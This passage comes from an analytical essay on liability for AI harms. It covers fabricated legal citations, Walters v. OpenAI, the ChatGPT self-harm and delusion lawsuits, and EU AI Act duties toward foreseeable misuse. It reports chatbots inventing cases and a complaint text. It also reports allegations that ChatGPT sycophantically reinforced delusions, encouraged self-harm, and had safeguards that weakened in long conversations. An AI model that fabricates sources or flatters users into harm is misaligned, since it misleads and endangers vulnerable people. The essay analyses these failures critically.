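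In ISO 21448's terms, an inability to recall a rare case is an insufficiency of performance, but a habit of guessing looks more like an insufficiency of specification, because the developer has rewarded the wrong behaviour. If no court had accepted Schwartz's argument about bankruptcy, the model should have told him there were no such cases. A model trained to earn points by always producing something is badly suited to saying that.

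### Error rates of legal research tools

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database of real decisions and gives the results to a language model. This reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. One reason, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that the usual grading of language models still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

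Even the lower rate makes checking necessary. If each answer independently had a 17% chance of containing a hallucination, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of receiving at least one. At a rate of 1%, the chance would still be almost 10%.

Current tools may do much better than those Magesh and colleagues tested. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature in 2026, in which researchers gave 20 models prompts that had exposed weaknesses in earlier models. The newest almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The researchers were testing academic references, but the result is encouraging for legal citations too.

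A developer can also add a safeguard that looks up every citation before the user sees it. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that detects hallucinations, so this is practical. But confirming that a case exists is simpler than confirming that it supports the argument. A lookup alone would miss the quarter of errors in LawDistrict's sample that misdescribed real cases.

### Do the continuing cases show that warnings fail?

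Chatbots carry notices that they can make mistakes, and the publicity around *Mata* gave lawyers a much stronger warning. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had expected it to "inoculate" many of them, but later called this assumption naive. Some lawyers kept citing invented cases even after a judge had warned them personally. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer cited another invented case while the court was still considering whether to punish him for earlier ones. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 in fees and costs.

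Judges have also issued orders with fabricated citations. In October 2026, a federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case in which a law clerk had used AI to draft an order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) records that the order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislative text.

These examples show that warnings are not enough for some people, but the number of cases cannot show how often warnings fail, because nobody knows how many filings use AI, how many lawyers heed the warnings, or how many fake citations go undetected. If 1,000 AI-assisted filings led to 10 cases one year and 10,000 led to 50 the next, the number of cases would rise fivefold while the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. Courts and opponents may also have become better at spotting fakes, which would raise the count even if filers were no more careless.

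Medical publishing has a better measure, a true rate. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and found that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate covers all papers, whether or not their authors used AI, so wider AI use could explain the rise even if each user was as careful as before. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app had put a fake reference into one of his own papers and that several reviewers missed it before an editor noticed.

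The number of court cases may now be falling. Robert gives quarterly totals for 2026 of 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. If he is right, changes to the product reduced the number of cases after three years of notices and fines had failed to, as one would expect from ISO's ranking. But the fall is recent, and the latest totals may rise as Charlotin learns of more decisions. Heavier penalties could also have contributed to the fall.

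### Walters v. OpenAI

A developer did have to answer in court for a hallucination in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters says that when Riehl asked for the complaint itself, ChatGPT invented the entire text and gave the wrong case number, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

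Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her opinion. She reasoned that a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. In Cason's view, a reasonable user in his position would not have believed it without checking.

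The disclaimers in this case were more specific than a general notice about mistakes. The think tank AEI notes that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl also sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to notice the error. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that disclaimers protect ordinary readers, and it does not settle what would happen if a reader believed the output and repeated it. Walters never saw the notices on Riehl's screen, and they could protect his reputation only if Riehl heeded them.

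Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, whereas the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case had named specific safeguards. Walters also did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Goldman observes that OpenAI, as the largest company in its field, in effect sets the standard a court would judge it by.

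Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages, which made his claim an especially weak test of a developer's liability. Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a poor case, but warns that if disclaimers like these can defeat a defamation claim, similar lawsuits will fail.

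## The ChatGPT self-harm lawsuits: misuse as a defence

OpenAI has blamed the user's conduct in a lawsuit over a suicide that followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. But a court can hardly expect a teenager in a mental health crisis to check what a chatbot tells him, as it can expect a lawyer to look up a citation. Dozens of people have since sued or threatened to sue over suicides, delusions, medical advice and violence. Almost everything the public knows about these cases comes from one side's allegations, and by early December 2026 there were no reports of a court finding that ChatGPT was defective or had caused a death.

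### Raine v. OpenAI

Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started discussing suicidal thoughts with it. He died in April 2025, aged 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot gave their son information about methods and encouraged him, that its design was defective, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about.

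Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the parents' claim that the death was no "glitch" but "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They say ChatGPT worked as OpenAI had designed it and that OpenAI could have foreseen the result. They also allege that the company's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of their son Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an account of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, adds the allegation that OpenAI had the technical means to intervene and did not use them.

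OpenAI responded in November 2025 that, if anything caused the harm, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. The company cited terms that forbid users to seek advice about suicide or self-harm, and a clause in which users agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. It also disputed the cause of death, saying Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. The chat logs are not public, so outsiders cannot check either account. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

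OpenAI's five labels mean different things. A use can be unauthorised (forbidden by the terms) and unintended (not what the company designed for) but still foreseeable. Only "unforeseeable use" would excuse a maker under ISO's standards. Defendants commonly plead every label that might apply, so the list is a poor guide to what OpenAI would argue at trial.

### How US product law treats misuse

American product liability law varies by state, but its approach to misuse resembles ISO's. A manufacturer has to make a product reasonably safe for the uses it can foresee, including some it did not intend. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though its maker meant it for sitting. If somebody burns the chair for warmth and inhales fumes from the varnish, the maker has a much better defence.

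Unforeseeable misuse generally defeats a claim. Foreseeable misuse usually does not, but it can reduce compensation under comparative fault, as the driver's conduct did in the Key Largo verdict against Tesla. In California, where the Raines sued, misuse is a complete defence only if the defendant proves that it was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable.

OpenAI may have a stronger defence in the law on suicide. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are liable only if they had a duty to prevent it. A hospital has that duty towards a patient in its custody, but a software company does not have custody of its users. Comparative fault may help OpenAI less, because jurors who readily blamed a driver for reaching for his phone might be reluctant to blame a 16-year-old for confiding in a chatbot.

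### What a prohibition in the terms shows

OpenAI's terms support its claim that it did not intend people to use ChatGPT in this way. They also suggest that it expected some people to do so, since companies seldom forbid uses they have not thought of. However, treating every prohibition as an admission that the company expected the misuse would be unfair, because it would penalise companies for writing clear terms and reward vague ones.

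Even without the terms of use, the Raines can show that OpenAI foresaw conversations about self-harm, because it had built safeguards for them. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025), published the day the Raines sued, describes how the company had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. ChatGPT also referred people who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines, and separate software blocked some answers that broke the rules.

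OpenAI's better argument is that it acted on what it foresaw. ISO requires designers to reduce the risk from foreseeable misuse, not to eliminate it, and a death does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate. But this argument is hard to reconcile with "unforeseeable use". To make both arguments, OpenAI would have to say that it foresaw the questions but not how a user might get past the refusals, which is difficult given its own statements about long conversations.

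The prohibition also does little to protect someone like Adam, because a person in crisis is unlikely to check a contract. Under the medical standard IEC 62366-1, his conduct would count as abnormal use only if OpenAI had no further reasonable way to control the risk through the interface. Thubron reports that after the lawsuit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, so the company had at least one more measure available. The value of that measure is debatable, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may also turn away a teenager who has told nobody else.

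### What OpenAI knew about its users and its safeguards

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had claimed more than 700 million weekly users that August, so the estimate corresponds to roughly a million people a week, which makes these conversations hard to call unforeseeable.

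The estimate is weaker evidence in *Raine* than it appears, because OpenAI published it six months after Adam's death. It will matter more in lawsuits over later deaths. The estimate is also uncertain because such conversations are difficult to detect, and it does not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress.

OpenAI's August 2025 statement is relevant to capability limits. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a crisis line number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI added that its blocking software sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

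Under ISO 21448, both weaknesses would be performance insufficiencies in a safeguard, like the driver-monitoring camera that fails to notice a sleeping driver. The triggering condition for the first is a long conversation, which is ordinary use and breaks no rule. The people most likely to talk to a chatbot for months may also be the loneliest or most distressed, so the safeguard may be weakest for the users who most need it.

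The statement does not establish what happened in Adam's conversations. OpenAI also gives no date for its discovery, writing only that it had learned of the problem "over time". The date matters to the failure-to-warn claim because a company cannot warn of a danger it does not know about and could not have discovered.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, the older model that Adam used. It also reports that OpenAI put the updated model's reliability at over 95%, even in longer and more challenging conversations. If a safeguard worked for 95% of a million people, it would still fail 50,000. The 50,000 is only a rough indication, because most real conversations are easier than the tests and many failures would be minor. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize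 context in sensitive conversations* announced another update to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually.

The Raines can use these improvements to argue that a safer design was possible. OpenAI can reply that it did not yet know how to build one in April 2025. But the parents also say OpenAI's monitoring system had already flagged Adam's messages. If so, OpenAI did not need a more capable model to know that something was wrong, though it would still have had to decide what to do. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

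### The coordinated cases and sycophancy

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with eleven other California cases against OpenAI. Coordination puts the cases under one judge, who manages evidence and motions. It is not a ruling on whether the claims are true, and the cases may still be tried separately. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it.

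The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* includes a breakdown from the plaintiffs' motion and warns that the motion is partisan. Of the eight cases described in the motion, five concern deaths, including those of two minors. The other three concern delusions or suicidal thoughts in people who survived. All eight involve GPT-4o. The plaintiffs blame features that they say made users psychologically dependent: a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, encouragement to keep talking, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy".

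Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In August 2025 OpenAI listed it among the problems it was working on, said that it did not aim to hold people's attention, and reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) describes a bias towards telling users what they want to hear as currently inherent in generative AI. If that is right, sycophancy was a capability limit that no developer had overcome, which helps a defendant wherever the law considers the state of the art.

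The plaintiffs call ChatGPT's agreement with users a deliberate choice. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The Decoder describes an earlier effort by OpenAI to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like, and a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among the product's competitors. However, a company can want a friendly chatbot without wanting one that agrees with a user's despair.

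ISO 21448's term "insufficiency of specification" seems to fit best. A developer may reward agreeable answers without specifying when the model should stop agreeing. OpenAI came close to acknowledging such a gap for young people when it wrote that it had historically "specified a single ideal model behavior for all of our users".

This classification only partly supports each side. Under it, OpenAI did not want the harmful behaviour, but the behaviour was not simply a limit of the technology either, because the developer decides what to reward. The dispute matters less for a hazard analysis. Whether OpenAI chose sycophancy or failed to remove it, the user did not cause it, so only the developer can correct it.

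### Medical advice, delusions and violence

The harms in the wider litigation have different causes, and the misuse defence is stronger against some claims than others. The middle two columns of the table contain allegations.

| Harm | What ChatGPT did wrong | What the user did | Closest engineering category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness after wrong medical advice | Gave inaccurate advice | Relied on it and delayed treatment | Capability limit combined with overreliance |
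| Delusions | Agreed with false beliefs and elaborated on them | Shared the beliefs over weeks or months | Functional insufficiency, with a vulnerable user as the triggering condition |
| Violence against others | Deepened a delusion or supplied useful information | Threatened or attacked someone | Deliberate abuse, sometimes combined with an insufficiency |

The medical claims most resemble the fabricated citations. A Florida pastor alleges in his complaint that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (summarised in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). OpenAI replied that it never designed ChatGPT to replace a healthcare provider and that its terms warn against relying on it as the sole source of medical guidance,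 according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*.

That reply relies on intended use. It would be stronger if patients could check medical advice as easily as lawyers can check a citation, but in the experiments on medical chatbots, people were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct suggestions. In the Walters case, where a disclaimer helped OpenAI, the journalist who received it already knew that ChatGPT made things up. A patient who believes the advice is in a weaker position, and anyone selling health information to the public can foresee that some people will act on it.

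Misuse is harder to find in the delusion cases. People are meant to talk to ChatGPT about their ideas, and someone with a delusion usually does not know that it is one. OpenAI itself has given the example of a person who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. It said ChatGPT might fail to recognise the danger and, by exploring the idea with curiosity, "could subtly reinforce it".

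Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two more suits over psychosis, filed in October, and one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations about suffering and death. If they can prove this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that he misused the chatbot by raising those subjects.

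These plaintiffs will still find it difficult to prove causation. Delusions also occur in people who have never used a chatbot, and someone who is becoming ill may use one more as a result. A plaintiff therefore has to show that ChatGPT made the illness worse, not just that the person used it while ill. Some may also have trouble showing the kind of injury the law requires. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a New York federal court that dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury in such cases. California's courts do not have to follow that ruling.

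Violence against other people is the closest to deliberate abuse, and it changes the argument because the victim never used ChatGPT. The victim accepted no terms of use and misused nothing, so OpenAI cannot reduce the compensation by blaming the victim's conduct, though it can still blame the attacker. In suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to report credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

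Whether violence was foreseeable depends on how specific the foresight has to be. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can predict that a few will be violent, but it usually cannot tell which ones. *Doe v. OpenAI* is unusual because the plaintiff says the company had been told about a particular man. According to her complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's belief that powerful people were pursuing him. In August 2025, an automated system flagged him for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and closed his account. An employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it. The plaintiff reported him to OpenAI in November as her stalker, and the police arrested him in January 2026.

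If these allegations are true, the most important failure was a person's decision to overrule the automated safeguard after it had detected the danger, not a capability limit. Improving the detector would therefore not address that failure. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, but this was an interim measure, not a finding of liability. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued.

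In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates have sued OpenAI, and the case brought for Adams is among the twelve in San Francisco. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed the son's case to continue separately. The judge reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's. The difference matters for the misuse defence because OpenAI can argue that Soelberg shared the blame for both deaths, but cannot argue the same of his mother.

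### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law applies only to products, and courts have long hesitated to treat words and ideas as products. The main ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had helped develop the technology.

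In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in the app, but not claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also reasoned that the companies owed a duty of care, even though they never had custody of Sewell, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

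Conway was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and made no finding about what caused the death. Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case, leaving 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Unless it is reopened, no court will test her allegations.

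Goldman calls Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection seems too strong for a missing age check, which an engineer can describe without reading any conversations. It is serious for sycophancy, which comes from training but exists only in what the chatbot writes. Goldman also worries about the ruling that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. On that reasoning, a company that supplies a language model might be liable for every product that other firms build with it.

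A California verdict against Meta and YouTube gives the plaintiffs some support. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the trial judge refused to overturn it in June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed a young user regardless of the content. Meta expects to win on appeal. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because Instagram's users write the posts, whereas OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's answers. This difference makes it harder for OpenAI to use the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, but it also makes design harder to separate from content.

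In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Field reports. After the plaintiffs amended some of those suits, the company asked the court in late November to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. Winning on this point would not end every case, because the Raines also claim negligence, which does not require a product but depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

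### The eight state suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others.

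The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also allege a public nuisance and seek penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works (Report, 2026, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for younger users (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*).

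Misuse is a weaker defence against the states' claims than against the families' claims. A state has to prove what the company told the public and why it was misleading, and a user's later conduct does not affect either point. Marketing also affects what counts as misuse, as it does under the European guidance on intended use. If OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people, as the states allege, a teenager who confided in it was arguably using it as intended, whatever the terms of use said.

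The states still have to prove that the safety claims were specific enough to mislead anyone. OpenAI's August 2025 post may help the company here, although it hurts the company in *Raine*, because a firm that announces that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is not hiding the problem, at least after the announcement. The states can reply that parents see advertisements more often than they read a company's blog.

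## European Union law: duties for providers and deployers

American courts decide after an injury whether a company should have foreseen how people would use its product. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires some companies to assess the foreseeable uses of an AI system before they sell it and while it is in use. Most of these duties do not apply until December 2027. The revised Product Liability Directive separately covers compensation for injuries caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

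The AI Act's main safety duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products such as lifts, AI systems that are themselves regulated products, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally, so someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

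### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation all help to specify that use. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, criticises the Act for not explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines the intention, although the definition names the provider. The handbook also objects that businesses cannot tell whether a court might infer an unstated intention, and this objection is harder to answer.

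The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". ISO's definition for machinery mentions only human behaviour. Suppose an employer connects a program that ranks job applications to another that automatically rejects everyone below tenth place. The maker of the ranking program expected a person to read the list, but nobody does. Under the Act, the maker has to consider such a combination if it is foreseeable.

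The definition does not mention the user's motives and, unlike the European guidance on standards, does not exclude unlawful use, so deliberate abuse can count as foreseeable misuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, takes this approach in a new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent. Providers must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around their safeguards.

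### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in intended use. It must also evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, include any discovered after sale, and adopt measures against them. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable.

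The measures follow nearly the same order as ISO's: design as far as technically feasible, then controls, then information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. The provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect deployers to have. A provider selling to statisticians might reasonably explain a margin of error in the manual, while one selling to small restaurants might need to build a warning into the system or prevent it from ranking applicants whose scores are almost equal.

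The Act is less clear about what a provider must do once it has evaluated a foreseeable misuse. The step on adopting measures refers only to risks identified in intended use. A later paragraph refers to all the risks identified and evaluated, and Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for measures against risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The broader reading seems right, because there would be little point in evaluating misuse and then ignoring it. But a provider could cite the narrower wording in its defence.

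Recital 65 also says that providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. This exception could matter a great deal for language models, since further training is one of the main ways to change how they respond. A provider might argue that it can rely on filters and instructions instead, even where training would work better.

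Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It does not make the provider responsible for how many managers an employer hires or how much time they have. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, but those thresholds need only suit the intended purpose.

Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the circumstances in which intended use or foreseeable misuse could create risks. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

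### One recruitment tool, three events

Suppose a company (the provider) sells a hotel chain (the deployer) a tool that ranks job applications. The tool comes with instructions for managers to read each application before looking at its rank. The table shows the duties each would have once the high-risk rules apply.

| Event | Closest engineering category | Provider's main duties | Deployer's main duties |
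|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks good applicants badly | Capability limit | Improve the design, test it, disclose its accuracy and limits | Supply suitable data, monitor the tool, report risks and suspend use |
| A manager follows the ranking blindly | Foreseeable misuse | Make oversight practical and help people stay aware of automation bias | Assign competent, trained people with enough authority and support |
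| The chain uses the tool to choose whom to dismiss | Foreseeable misuse | Consider the use if it is foreseeable | Follow the instructions, or take on the provider's duties after a substantial modification |

In the first event, the tool ranks applicants with career breaks near the bottom because its training data included few such people. The tool has no bug, and the hotel chain has followed the instructions. The provider should have looked for this weakness, reduced it as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, reported how well the tool works for particular groups. If the problem appears only after sale, the provider should detect it through monitoring and carry out a new assessment.

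Under Article 26, the hotel chain, as a deployer, must still monitor the tool's operation. If it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk of the kind the Act specifies, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. If the chain controls the tool's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, so it would be responsible for outdated job descriptions, for example. The chain must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the rankings break EU discrimination law, this may be a "serious incident", which the chain must report immediately, first to the provider.

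In the second event, the ranking is usually good, and a busy manager interviews the top five applicants without reading the other applications. The provider could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable, because Article 14 names automation bias. The provider must supply the tool in a way that enables its overseers to stay aware of this bias. The hotel chain must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager with one afternoon to read 400 applications probably lacks that support, even if the tool's interface is good.

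Laux and Ruschemeier object that these duties do not match the causes of automation bias. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer has no matching duty to make its staff aware of it. They also argue that the Act pays too little attention to design and context as causes. The duty would also be difficult to enforce because, in a hiring case, an authority would have to show that the manager deferred to the tool, and there may be no agreement on who should have been interviewed.

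Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that awareness is also a weak remedy. It might be better to hide the ranking until the manager has recorded an opinion of each applicant, as with the X-ray program. Article 14 allows providers to meet the oversight requirement with built-in measures, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. On its own, it would let the seller leave this measure to the hotel chain's procedures. Article 9 makes that harder to justify because it puts design ahead of information and training.

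The Act regulates behaviour more directly in one field, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. There are possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. No such rule applies to recruitment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

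In the third event, the hotel chain has a poor season and uses the recruitment tool to decide which employees to dismiss. Article 25 makes a customer the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, but only if the system was not high-risk already. A recruitment tool is high-risk from the start, so this rule does not make the hotel chain the provider.

The hotel chain would instead become the provider if it made a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the tool on staff appraisals would probably qualify. If the chain only uploads its employees' files, it can argue that it has not changed the system. If that argument succeeded, the chain would remain a deployer that had ignored the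 instructions, and the seller would remain the provider.

If the chain had used an ordinary document-sorting program to choose whom to dismiss, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system and taken on all the duties of one. Oddly, it might have lighter duties for misusing a tool that is already high-risk. This is partly logical because the recruitment tool still has a provider with high-risk duties and the document sorter does not. But the seller assessed its tool for hiring and may know nothing about how it ranks existing staff. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the point.

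When a customer becomes the provider, the original company is no longer the provider of that system. It must still cooperate, which under the 2026 amendments includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A company is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

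### General-purpose models

Unlike the maker of a recruitment tool, the maker of a general chatbot cannot state its purpose in a sentence. The same problem, a missing specification, arose in OpenAI's analysis of Codex. If the purpose is whatever the provider's terms allow, the provider can change it by editing those terms. If the purpose is everything the chatbot can do, almost every chatbot counts as a recruitment tool, because it can be used for recruitment.

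The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. The Commission considers this particularly likely if the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the same use. For instance, a company that forbids recruitment uses in its terms could not rely on that exclusion if it also ran an advertisement in which a manager asks the chatbot to sort job applications.

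The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, unless the provider has clearly excluded those purposes in all its documents. It warns that this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

The draft also blurs the Act's distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose, but the draft uses foreseeability to help decide what that purpose is. The same predictable use could therefore count as intended if the provider says nothing about it and as misuse if the provider forbids it clearly and consistently. This is a sensible way to discourage vague marketing, but it also means that a more capable chatbot may acquire more intended purposes, because more high-risk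 uses become feasible.

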